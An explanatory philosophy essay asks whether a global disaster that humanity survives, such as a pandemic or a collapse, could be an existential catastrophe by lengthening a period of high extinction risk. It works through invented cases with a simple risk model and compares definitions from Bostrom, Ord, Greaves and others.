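# Whether a long disaster that humanity survives can be an existential catastrophe by prolonging a time of high danger

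## The question and the terms it uses

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or ruins its long-term prospects, and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. Extinction is the obvious example, but most writers on the subject also count some disasters that leave people alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives examples in which humanity survives but never recovers: a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a worldwide dictatorship that technology makes permanent, and a change in climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

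A non-extinction catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that does great harm but leaves survivors able to continue. An example would be a pandemic that kills a large part of the world's population, after which the survivors rebuild and their descendants carry on. Some writers think such a disaster might affect even the next million years, although its harm seems at first to fall mainly on the people who live through it. They think humanity is passing through a limited period of unusually high danger, the "time of perils", and that anything that prolongs this period gives humanity more chances to destroy itself. If they are right, a disaster with many survivors might still do existential damage.

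The question is difficult partly because the definition of existential catastrophe is disputed. Some definitions, including the one ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) follows in *Extinction of the human species*, cover extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning what humanity and its successors could still achieve. Others count an event as an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability and measured relative to immediate, painless extinction. The looser phrase "global catastrophic risk" is also common and usually covers any risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* warns against using it interchangeably with "existential risk".

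### Why writers set extinction apart

The practice of separating extinction from lesser disasters owes much to a comparison in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) of three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between the first two, but thought the difference between the second and third "very much greater". The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so killing the last 1% may prevent nearly all of civilised history. Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree because of the happiness that would never exist. People who see little value in the sum of happiness might also agree if they care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world.

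The comparison depends on what happens to the surviving 1%. If they rebuild and have the long history that Parfit had in mind, the 99% war does very little damage to the distant future. If the war leaves them much more likely to die out a century later, the difference in how bad the two wars are is smaller.

Nick Beckstead discussed this point in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), where he distinguished events that kill hundreds of millions of people from events that kill everyone. He wrote that people who care most about the very long term often concentrate on extinction because they assume humanity would recover from anything less with its prospects more or less intact. Beckstead also thought recovery significantly more likely than not. But for almost every hazard he knew of, with advanced artificial intelligence as the possible exception,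 he thought the survivable version far more probable than the fatal one. Because of that difference, even a modest chance of lasting damage from a survivable catastrophe could make the two kinds of event roughly comparable in importance. Lasting damage could come from what he called a "risky stall", in which scientific progress stops for a long time and another catastrophe kills everyone during the pause.

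### The time of perils

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a progression that may have happened on many worlds. Life forms slowly, intelligence evolves, and intelligent beings discover that nature has laws and that knowledge of these laws can be used to save or take lives on an enormous scale. They very quickly gain the means to alter their whole world. Some civilisations limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

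Sagan thought humanity had entered this stage recently. People invented nuclear weapons in 1945 but did not understand the global consequences of a nuclear war until 1983. They invented CFCs in the 1920s and 1930s and learned only in 1974 that these chemicals attack the ozone layer. Technologies then under development probably held other undiscovered dangers, some of them worse. But the technology that made self-destruction possible also made it possible to leave the planet, and Sagan argued that self-sufficient communities on many worlds would protect humanity from a catastrophe on any one of them. The critical stage would then last only a few centuries, less than one ten-millionth of the Earth's history.

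Derek Parfit came to a similar view. MacAskill (2020), in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, quotes the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), where Parfit called the next few centuries humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period" and said that humanity would survive it by acting wisely. In the third volume, Parfit (2017) added that if humanity gets through those centuries, its descendants or successors could end the risks by spreading through the galaxy. MacAskill points out that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it. Parfit came closest to an argument in a 2015 talk, where he gave the example of a very large asteroid and said that settling other parts of space would guard against many such dangers.

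Toby Ord's version puts less weight on space. In *The Precipice* (2020), he argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself without gaining enough wisdom, meaning the maturity, foresight and ability to coordinate that it needs to use that power safely. His solution is "existential security", a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". The risk must stay low because even small risks accumulate over time. In a passage reproduced in *What is existential security?*, Ord calculates that with a steady risk of 1% a century, humanity would last only another hundred centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

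Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, describes the time of perils hypothesis as the view that existential risk stays high for some centuries and then, if humanity survives them, falls to a low level. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

### The argument

Put together, these ideas give an argument that a survivable disaster can be an existential catastrophe:

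1. Existential risk is high now.
2. If humanity lasts long enough, the risk will fall to a low level and stay there.
3. Some disasters that humanity would survive would delay that fall.
4. A disaster of this sort therefore lowers the chance that humanity ever reaches existential security.
5. So it may be an existential catastrophe, even though humanity survives it.

Some well-known thinkers claim that risk is high now, though their estimates are for different outcomes. Thorstad collects several: Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of a collapse of civilisation by then at 50%, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

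The claim that the risk will later fall is separate and bolder, because it concerns technologies and institutions that do not exist yet. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman, who expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because cheap detection and sterilisation would make people safe from biological threats. The argument depends on some such expectation. MacAskill observes that if extinction risk is high and stays high indefinitely, humanity cannot expect a very long future anyway. In that case, a disaster that set progress back by a century would not delay anything of great value, because no safe period was coming.

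A disaster's setback is the extra time it adds before humanity reaches existential security. A setback lowers the chance of reaching security only if danger builds up over time, as a driver's risk of a crash builds up with hours on the road. This kind of danger is called "state risk". If all the danger came from a fixed number of hazardous steps, such as the first use of some new weapon, taking those steps a century later would not necessarily make them more dangerous. The argument also works only if the disaster leaves the yearly danger roughly unchanged or raises it. A disaster that frightened governments into serious precautions might delay existential security and still improve the odds of reaching it. Beckstead doubted that this benefit would outweigh the harm, because people tend to learn a narrow lesson from a disaster. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, gave people reason to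 prepare for later pandemics but did much less to prepare them for nuclear weapons.

The conclusion uses the word "may" because lowering humanity's chance of safety does not necessarily destroy its prospects. How large a reduction counts as destroying them depends on the definition of existential catastrophe.

### Two invented cases

Two imaginary disasters make the argument easier to test. Their numbers are assumed, since nobody has measured how dangerous a century is or knows how long either disaster would hold humanity back.

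In **Case A**, a pandemic kills a quarter of humanity, or about two billion people at today's population. The survivors reach existential security one century later than humanity otherwise would have. The danger of an existential catastrophe is 20% per century both before and after the pandemic.

In **Case B**, power and communications fail across several continents, which sets humanity back two centuries. Dangerous weapons survive. The danger in the added time is 40% a century, twice that in Case A.

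The 20% in Case A is the round number Thorstad uses to represent a pessimistic view of the present century. Holding it fixed isolates the effect of time, because humanity becomes no more reckless or better armed but spends another hundred years exposed. The Black Death is the only rough precedent for the death toll. By the estimates that GiveWell cites, it killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population from 1346 to 1350, while the 1918 influenza killed 3–5% and the Second World War 2–4%. We can't tell from these disasters whether a century's delay is realistic, because the Black Death came before the rapid scientific progress of recent centuries and so had little of it to interrupt, and the later disasters were far smaller.

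Case B changes both the length of the delay and the level of danger. Beckstead gave a reason why a society too damaged to advance might also be more dangerous to itself. A disaster could destroy its ability to invent new technologies but leave it able to use existing ones. A world that could no longer develop new vaccines might still have its warheads, along with new reasons for conflict between states.

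Case B also has no stated death toll. The number of people a disaster kills doesn't determine how long it delays humanity, and the argument is about the delay. By the simplest calculation, the added danger removes a fifth of humanity's chance of reaching existential security in Case A and nearly two-thirds of it in Case B.

### Catastrophe, risk and risk factor

People who discuss such cases often treat three different questions as one: whether the disaster is itself an existential catastrophe, whether it is an existential risk because it threatens to bring one about, and whether it merely raises the risk of one.

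Suppose that the pandemic in Case A strikes, and that during the extra century a war fought with engineered diseases kills everyone. The war is an existential catastrophe. It is much less clear that the pandemic was one, because most of the loss happened later and by other means. Greaves considers a requirement that would count only the harm contained in the event itself, but finds that it would exclude even extinction. Nearly all of the loss from extinction lies in the centuries that never happen, outside any natural boundary of the event. A delay between the disaster and the loss therefore cannot disqualify the pandemic.

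Some limit seems necessary, though. In another of Greaves's examples, someone helps a stranger across a road and, through unforeseeable effects on which people are later born, causes a permanent dictatorship a century later. Calling the good deed an existential catastrophe sounds strange. One important difference is that anyone could have predicted that the pandemic would add to the danger, if the argument's premises are true.

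In another case, the earlier event is clearly an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, with no possibility of rebellion or escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The paper places the catastrophe at the regime's takeover, because after that it was only a matter of time until something destroyed humanity. Case A has a similar order of events, but the pandemic leaves humanity a four-in-five chance of surviving the added century, whereas the takeover left it no way out.

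The question about risk is asked before anything has happened. A risk is a chance and a pandemic is an event, but some writers confuse the two. Convergence Analysis gives the example of a paper on biological threats that discussed a pandemic's chance of "causing an existential risk", which could mean causing extinction or only causing some chance of extinction. In careful usage, a possible pandemic poses an existential risk if it might lead to an existential catastrophe, whether or not the pandemic would itself be one. Any worldwide pandemic has at least a tiny chance of ending in extinction, so saying that one poses an existential risk is uninformative without an estimate of how large the risk is.

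An existential risk factor is something that raises existential risk without being an existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Review of Books, introducing an interview with Ord, described risk factors as things that will not bring about humanity's demise but could leave people much more susceptible to the threats that would. If the first four steps of the argument hold, the pandemic in Case A is at least a risk factor, and the remaining dispute is over whether it is an existential catastrophe. A risk factor can still be serious. Once it has struck, a pandemic that removes a fifth of humanity's chance of reaching safety has done more harm to the long-term future than a direct threat of extinction with a probability of one in a thousand.

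## The argument that a longer period of danger is an existential loss

A disaster lengthens the time of perils only if it slows whatever would have ended that period. Most writers expect scientific and social progress to end it, so the argument starts with how a disaster might interrupt that progress. Nick Beckstead's post for GiveWell supposes that sustained scientific progress depends on enough scientists with the unwritten know-how of original research, enough able students to learn it from them, innovators who can turn the science into technology, and institutions that support the work. Fairly few places are strong in innovative science, so a disaster that hit those places hardest might stop progress for decades, or slow it worldwide to its pre-industrial pace.

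Beckstead called this very speculative, but took it seriously because nobody agrees on why the last few centuries went as they did. The historian David Christian told him that some form of industrialisation was almost inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations. Christian's evidence was that four parts of the world with little contact (Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific) had developed along similar lines at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought instead that the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that arose in Europe, and that without that culture no country would ever have had antibiotics or digital computers. Survivors would probably regain science eventually if Christian is right, but they might not if Mokyr is right.

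### What could go wrong during a stall

The most important danger here is Beckstead's "risky stall", in which a second catastrophe kills everyone while progress has stopped. In a long enough stall, even the low background rate of natural extinction events would matter. Weapons that people already know how to make would probably be a much greater danger, and Beckstead thought the risk would be especially serious if the first disaster came after the next generation of biological weapons. *The Risks of Stagnation*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's article in Works in Progress, similarly argues that a society that stops growing for any reason during the time of perils stays at high risk until a nuclear war or an environmental catastrophe eventually dooms it.

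Beckstead listed other ways a stall could do lasting damage. People might burn nearly all the accessible fossil fuel before they found a replacement, which would make it harder to industrialise again later. Climate change might build up for centuries in a world without the technology to deal with it. Scientific culture might never return, in which case humanity might never develop the technology to settle space.

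Social progress could also stall or reverse. A culture hostile to openness and toleration might come to dominate the world and stay dominant, so that even a technologically mature civilisation would make poor use of its future. Or states might go back to fighting one another. Beckstead noted that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme during the Cold War, and a similar programme with better technology could be far more destructive. He also worried that a poorer and more violent world would make irreversible mistakes with new technologies, such as genetic enhancement, geoengineering, or a superintelligent AI built by less careful scientists for an authoritarian government.

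Most of these routes involve permanent damage, and a sceptic can reply that a full recovery would avoid it. Beckstead partly agreed, writing that if he were confident a disaster would only "set back the clock", and civilisation would then replay itself essentially unchanged, he might conclude that only something like extinction could alter the long-term trajectory.

If a disaster makes humanity repeat part of a time of perils, it causes a loss even if the survivors recover fully. Suppose they rebuild everything, with the same values and plenty of resources. They still have to live through dangerous years that humanity would otherwise have avoided, and they may not survive them. The argument is strongest in this form because it doesn't depend on the disaster itself causing lasting damage.

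### The value of a future that starts with danger

To put a number on the loss, it helps to have a model of the time of perils. Thorstad supplies one, which extends earlier work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He uses it to ask how much it is worth to reduce existential risk, but it works equally well for a delay. It has four basic quantities:

- *v* is the value of a century of human existence, which Thorstad takes to be the same for every century.
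- *r* is the chance that humanity goes extinct in any one century of the time of perils.
- *N* is the number of dangerous centuries still to come.
- *s* is the much lower chance of extinction per century after that.

If the danger never falls, humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. Multiplying each century's value by the chance of surviving it and adding the results gives Vperil = v(1 − r)/r, the value of a future that stays dangerous forever. At r = 20%, Vperil is worth only four centuries of human existence. The same sum with s in place of r gives Vsafe, the value of a future that starts out safe. At s = 0.1%, Vsafe is worth 999 centuries.

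The actual future, on this hypothesis, has N dangerous centuries followed by safety. Its value is:

V(N) = Vperil + (1 − r)^N × (Vsafe − Vperil)

Here (1 − r)^N is the chance of getting through the whole dangerous period, and Vsafe − Vperil is how much better a safe future is than a permanently dangerous one. If two dangerous centuries remain, each with a 20% risk, the chance of reaching safety is 64%. The future is then worth 4 + 0.64 × 995, or about 641 centuries.

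### What a setback removes

A setback of d centuries changes N to N + d and leaves everything else alone. The value lost is the difference between V(N) and V(N + d):

V(N) − V(N + d) = (1 − r)^N × [1 − (1 − r)^d] × (Vsafe − Vperil)

To get the share lost, divide this by V(N). If the safe future is vast, Vperil is tiny in comparison and can be ignored. Both the loss and the original value are then multiples of (1 − r)^N × Vsafe, which cancels, and what remains is very simple:

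share lost ≈ 1 − (1 − r)^d

The share of the future's value that is lost equals the chance of going extinct during the added time. Nearly all the value lies after the dangerous period, so lowering the chance of getting there by a fifth lowers the future's value by about a fifth. This share does not depend on how many dangerous centuries humanity already faced.

The table applies the formula to several levels of danger, assuming that the danger is spread evenly over each century. The third row uses Ord's estimate for the present century.

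| Danger per century | Lost in ten years | Lost in one century | Setback that removes half | Setback that removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 69 centuries | 229 centuries |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 13.5 centuries | 45 centuries |
| 1 in 6 | 1.8% | 17% | 3.8 centuries | 12.6 centuries |
| 20% | 2.2% | 20% | 3.1 centuries | 10.3 centuries |

If existential risk is 20% a century, prolonging the danger by ten years reduces the expected value of the future by about 2%. That is a large loss for a decade's delay, because the future after the danger would last many thousands of centuries. At 1% a century, the same delay reduces the expected value by 0.1%, and only a setback longer than recorded history would halve it.

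The approximation is good in the example above, where an extra century lowers the value of the future from 641 centuries to 513, a loss of 19.9%. The approximation is less accurate when the dangerous period is long or the later period isn't very safe. The next table gives the exact share of the future's value that a one-century setback removes when the danger is 20% a century.

| Later danger per century | 2 dangerous centuries left | 10 left | 20 left | 50 left |
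|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.8% | 14.4% | 4.3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 14.8% | 0.07% |
| 0.01% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 19.3% | 0.7% |

On the right of the table, humanity has so little chance of reaching safety that one more dangerous century hardly matters. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long, happy life would follow, it makes sense to spend a great deal on surviving the weekend. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well try to enjoy the time. Delaying the end of the danger would be a serious loss in the weekend case but almost no loss in the year-long case.

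Thorstad finds that, with two dangerous centuries left and a later danger of 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human existence. A one-century setback in the same conditions loses about 127 centuries, or eight times as much. The difference is this large because a setback lengthens the time of perils by a whole century. Shortening it by a century would have nearly the same effect as removing all the danger from one century, not just a tenth of it.

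### Case A, Case B and the danger in the added time

The pandemic in Case A adds one century to the period of danger, and the danger in that century is still 20%. The survivors have an 80% chance of getting through it, so the pandemic removes about 20% of the expected value of the future. This figure does not include the two billion deaths. It also excludes the poverty and grief of the following century, which are enormous by ordinary standards but small compared with a future of this length.

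Case B adds two centuries with a 40% danger in each. Humanity survives both with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the loss is 64%. The length of the setback and the raised danger both contribute to this loss. Two added centuries at the old 20% would have caused a loss of 36%, and one added century at 40% would have caused a loss of 40%.

A disaster that raises the risk lowers humanity's chance of survival even if it doesn't delay existential security. Suppose a disaster doubles the risk from 20% to 40% in a century that humanity had to live through anyway, and existential security arrives on schedule. The chance of surviving that century falls from 80% to 60%, a reduction of a quarter. By this measure, the disaster is worse than the pandemic in Case A.

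The danger may also change from decade to decade as weapons decay, governments fall and new technologies arrive. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski model to more complicated patterns of risk. For a setback, the added risk is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each added period.

This makes the length of a setback a poor guide to how much of the future's value it removes. Suppose a collapse destroys industry and weapons alike, and people farm for a thousand years before they industrialise again. Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe at one in ten thousand per century. If that were the only danger, the thousand years would remove about 0.1% of the future's value, though a small and scattered population might be more fragile than Ord's figure implies. At a risk of 20% a century, the same period would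 remove 89%. The greater loss would come after the farmers' descendants regained dangerous technology, because they would have to repeat the roughly eighty years since 1945 that humanity has already survived. At 20% a century, those years would remove about 16%.

### Adding the chance of never recovering

So far the survivors have always recovered. Permanent stagnation and the loss of essential resources can go into the calculation as a probability, q, that humanity never gets back on course. If a stagnant future is worth almost nothing compared with a safe and flourishing one, then:

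share lost = 1 − (1 − q) × (chance of surviving the added danger)

If q is 10%, the loss rises from 20% to 28% in Case A and from 64% to 68% in Case B. The increase is smaller in Case B because there was less left to lose.

Worse values and worse politics can be included in the same way. If the civilisation that finally reaches safety achieves only nine-tenths of the value the old one would have, the remaining value is multiplied by another 0.9, and the loss in Case A becomes 35%. These figures are invented, as is the 10%, but they show that the chance of recovery is separate from the loss caused by a longer period of danger. Beckstead thought recovery significantly more likely than not, which is a claim about q. Even if someone agreed with him and set q to zero, the 20% loss from the longer period of danger in Case A would remain.

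The factors must not overlap. If the 20% danger per century already includes the chance of permanent stagnation, including q separately counts that chance twice.

### Catastrophes that humanity might also survive

In Thorstad's model every catastrophe is final. This is a strong assumption in an argument about disasters that people survive, because they might survive the second disaster too. The forum writer Arepo dropped it in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* (2022), which sets out three models of what might follow a collapse. In each model, civilisation is in one of these states: extinct, struggling to survive, preindustrial, industrial, in the time of perils, settled on more than one planet, or settled around more than one star. Arepo treats the last state as existential security. Each state has a fixed probability of leading to each of the others (a Markov chain), and Arepo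 asks how likely humanity is to reach existential security before it goes extinct.

In the simplest model, the "cyclical" one, the chances are the same each time round, so a civilisation that has collapsed five times has the same prospects as one reaching the same level of technology for the first time. A collapse still matters, because humanity has to pass through the earlier states again and could go extinct on the way.

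In the "decay" model, the chances depend on how many collapses have already happened. Arepo expects them mostly to get worse, because each civilisation uses up the resources easiest to reach. The first rebuilt society would probably still have coal, but later ones might find no fossil fuel worth extracting, and phosphorus for fertiliser might run out around the second or third. Humanity would then have a limited number of attempts, and a nuclear war that destroyed useful materials would be worse than a pandemic that left them for the survivors. But Arepo also considers a world with hundreds of attempts, each with a small chance of success. In that world, minor damage that lasts from one civilisation to the next, such as accumulated diseases or toxic metals, could add up to a large loss.

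Neither of these models can represent a disaster smaller than a collapse. Arepo's third model, the "perils-focused" model, divides the time of perils into years of progress. A civilisation normally moves forward one progress year at a time, but a disaster can move it backwards. For instance, the 2008 financial crisis might have set the world back a couple of progress years.

Arepo gives the example of an economic depression that sets the world back ten years. Arepo assumes that the risk of a collapse during the time of perils is 0.2% a year, so ten more years of exposure would raise the chance of a collapse by about 2%. If a collapse would lower humanity's chance of eventual success by 20%, the depression would reduce long-term expected value by 20% of 2%, or 0.4%. Arepo offers these numbers only as a very rough indication, and remarks that 0.4% is small compared with the loss from extinction.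 Depressions could still be in the same range of importance as direct extinction risks if they are much more likely or much easier to prevent.

A yearly risk of 0.2% comes to about 18% a century, which is close to the danger in Case A. Yet the loss from the decade is 0.4% in Arepo's example and 2.2% in the table above. The difference arises almost entirely because the second disaster in the table is extinction, which loses everything, while in Arepo's example it is a collapse from which humanity usually recovers, which loses only a fifth. If the 20% danger in Case A were a danger of collapse, and each collapse lowered the chance of success by a fifth, the pandemic would remove about 4% of the future's value. Estimates of the present danger therefore can't be put directly into the formula. Martin Rees's 50% was for a collapse of civilisation, while Ord's one in six was for an existential catastrophe,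 so using Rees's figure as r would badly overstate the loss.

A later paper, *An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo 2023), gives reasons to think that a collapse might be worse than this. It separates the present time of perils from any future one. Later civilisations would have to get through their own equivalents of the Cuban missile crisis just to reach today's level, with almost no fossil fuels, though they would have at least one earlier disaster to learn from, which might help.

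Arepo's *Fruit picking as an existential risk* (2025) then assumes that scarcity makes each new time of perils longer. In its most pessimistic resource scenario, a rebuilt civilisation needs sixteen times as long to get through, so if the first time of perils lasts 120 years, the second lasts 1,920. With a danger of only 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of reaching the stars without a collapse is about 96% now, because 80 of the 120 years are already over. For the rebuilt civilisation it is about 15%. Arepo concludes that a collapse would be about 84% as bad as extinction. The calculation leaves out any third or later attempt, but it shows that a low yearly danger can greatly reduce the chance of success if it lasts for two thousand years. The weak point is the sixteenfold delay, which Arepo admits is extremely hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude.

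### What has to be true

The formula's arithmetic is sound, but it depends on several assumptions that are in doubt. One is that the dangerous period will end fairly soon, which Thorstad thinks unlikely. Another is that the danger builds up over time instead of coming only from particular steps.

The argument works only if the disaster delays safety by more than it delays danger. An economic collapse that delayed both vaccines and new pathogens by a century might leave the overall risk much the same, unless existing weapons are dangerous enough by themselves. Some people expect a delay to help. One possible benefit Beckstead considered was that a disaster might set back industry more than science and social progress, so that humanity would be more mature when it reached the most dangerous inventions. Soeren Mindermann, a commenter on his post, added that the people and institutions in charge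 might also improve in the extra time. Beckstead accepted that they might, but he saw no reason to expect a disaster to slow technology more than social progress. He thought a major change of course left more room for the danger to rise than to fall.

If Case A has two dangerous centuries still to come, the pandemic makes it three. For humanity's chance of reaching safety to stay at 64%, the danger would have to fall from 20% to just under 14% in each of the three. People would have to learn a great deal from the disaster to cut the risk by nearly a third and keep it that low for three hundred years, but this isn't impossible. A smaller improvement would still offset part of the loss.

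The calculation also assumes that a late start does no harm in itself. This seems reasonable for setbacks of a few centuries. Arepo cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that even a ten-million-year delay would make little relative difference to the value of settling the universe. Anyone who thinks lost time matters more would need to add the loss from delay to the figures above.

Finally, the share lost is an average over very different outcomes. In Case A, humanity has a four-in-five chance of getting through the extra century and losing almost none of its long future, and a one-in-five chance of losing everything. In expected value, this gamble is as bad as the certain loss of a fifth of the future. People who reject that way of weighing chances can accept every probability in the calculation and still deny that the pandemic did a fifth as much harm as extinction.

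## The view that a survivable disaster is not an existential catastrophe

Someone can accept every figure in the last section and still deny that Case A or Case B is an existential catastrophe. Some people use the term only for extinction. Others, including Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, also use it for a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but they would say that humanity has not lost its potential if the survivors can still recover.

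### Extinction only

Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered this definition before proposing their own. In their wording, an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. They liked the definition because extinction is a natural place to draw a line and everybody understands what "extinction" means.

This view also requires no opinion about what makes a future good. Greaves mentions that Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to her that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, for instance in scientific settings that discourage talk of values. She finds that the only existing definitions that are purely descriptive are those based on extinction.

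Many people don't call a disaster an existential catastrophe if humanity survives it. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, thought that writers more often used the term to mean human extinction than anything broader. ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes a broader definition but discusses only scenarios related to extinction, and so treats "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as interchangeable. Beckstead's post for GiveWell quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who contrasted a "full-blown existential catastrophe" with a "merely billions dead catastrophe". Muehlhauser thought that enough people would survive most disasters, in bunkers stocked with food and medicine, for the species to continue. The pandemic in Case A, which kills two billion people, fits his second description.

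The definition needs refining. Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the extinction has to be premature. The definition also shouldn't cover humans slowly evolving into another species, or leaving the Earth and living equally well elsewhere. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. Neither invented disaster comes close to that. If a war during the added century in Case A kills everyone, the war is the existential catastrophe and the pandemic is one of its causes.

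But the definition leaves out too much. Suppose the power failure in Case B reduced humanity to subsistence farming for its remaining half a million years. On the extinction definition, no existential catastrophe would occur until the last farmers died. Greaves rejects the definition for this reason. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also wanted a broader definition, and recommended that people who mean extinction say "extinction risk".

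### Permanent loss of potential

The wider definition goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the damage is "endurable" or "terminal". Damage is endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope with it, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Bostrom called a risk "existential" only if it was both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

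His examples of endurable global harms include a world war fought with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, and a temporary worldwide dark age. He thought such events serious, but wrote that for humankind as a whole even the world wars and the great plagues were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because none had determined the long-term fate of the species.

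In a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom reworded the definition of an existential risk to one that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, where that life continues, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which he explains as humanity becoming "locked into a bad set of futures". Greaves regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. He also omits the word "permanent", but Greaves notes that his discussion makes clear the destruction must be permanent.

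Ord applied the idea to real pandemics. In a passage from *The Precipice* that the blog post *existential risk and future of humanity* (2020) reproduces, he estimates that disease, war and occupation in the Americas after European contact may have killed as many as 10% of the world's people, and that the 1918 influenza killed between 3% and 6%. He writes that even events like these do not threaten humanity's long-term potential. Case A is at least two and a half times as deadly as the worse of the two, but on this view it is not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors can recover.

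Permanence matters because humanity's potential is what it could still do. A student who loses a year to illness can still become a doctor. Similarly, survivors who spend a century rebuilding can still have the long future that was open to them before, and a century is a tiny part of that future.

Greaves gives an example of a loss that is enormous but not permanent. A powerful sadist creates and tortures more people this century than the expected number who will live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. The total loss could be as great as the loss from extinction, yet humanity's prospects in 2200 are as good as ever. Greaves suggests that requiring the loss to be permanent could be useful for excluding such cases, because the realistic catastrophes that worry people would make the whole future worse.

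The lost fifth in Case A is temporary in the same sense. If two dangerous centuries remained before the pandemic, it adds a third and lowers humanity's chance of reaching safety from 64% to 51%. If people survive the next hundred years, the chance returns to 64%, and if they survive all three centuries, they are as secure as they would have been without the pandemic. If they don't survive, a later event, rather than the pandemic, makes the loss permanent.

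Torres objects that "permanent" is too strong, because the definition would not count a disaster as existential if civilisation recovered after being crippled for millions or even billions of years. The objection seems right about such extreme cases. A defender of the definition could respond by requiring only that the damage last for most of the time humanity might have had, which would still exclude a setback of one or two centuries.

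### Stagnation and slow recovery

Bostrom's 2013 article divides existential catastrophes into four classes, defined in relation to technological maturity, a state in which civilisation has nearly all the productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly have. The classes roughly match those to which Bostrom gave more colourful names in 2002.

| Class in 2013 | Name in 2002 | What happens |
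|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bang | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Crunch | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity |
| Flawed realisation | Shriek | Humanity reaches maturity in a form that is irremediably bad or achieves very little of what was possible |
| Subsequent ruination | Whimper | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them |

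Collapses are a kind of permanent stagnation. In an unrecovered collapse, civilisation falls and never regains its former level. Bostrom's 2002 article gives exhausted coal, oil and minerals as a possible cause, although surviving records of the old technology would make rebuilding easier. In a recurrent collapse, civilisation keeps recovering and falling again without reaching maturity. Humanity could also stagnate without collapsing, by staying at a plateau perhaps somewhat above its present level.

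A long recovery doesn't belong in any of the four classes. If people farm for a thousand years after a collapse, then industrialise again and reach technological maturity, they have not stagnated permanently, even if they collapse five times on the way. The hundred-year setback in Case A and the two-hundred-year setback in Case B are therefore not existential catastrophes, as long as the survivors eventually reach technological maturity.

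That condition makes the classes hard to apply at the time. Fifty years after the power failure in Case B, people living among the ruins could not tell whether they were in a slow recovery or an unrecovered collapse, because the difference depends on what happens centuries later. Greaves makes a similar point about a dictatorship that seems permanent. If the definition depends on how things actually turn out, nobody living under the dictatorship could be certain that its takeover was an existential catastrophe.

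Bostrom noticed that a delay might be an existential catastrophe even without a collapse. Many people alive today would like to live long enough to benefit from radically better technology. If a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible, then a delay that outlasts their lives destroys much of what was desirable. He wrote that on this assumption even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, unless medicine or the preservation of bodies kept people alive until then. The century lost in Case A would then be existential because today's people would miss what followed. Bostrom left the question of value unresolved, and this argument doesn't depend on a time of perils. But it shows that whether a delay is existential depends heavily on what "desirable" means. Torres adds that an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity would fulfil its potential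 by going back to hunting and gathering, and no fact about the world would prove that person wrong.

### How much must go, and how quickly

Few real disasters would remove either all of humanity's potential or none of it. Ord allows for this by also counting nearly complete losses as existential catastrophes. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he gives the example of a permanent collapse in which minor kinds of flourishing remain possible or there is "some remote chance of recovery". He leaves the threshold vague, but requires that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains".

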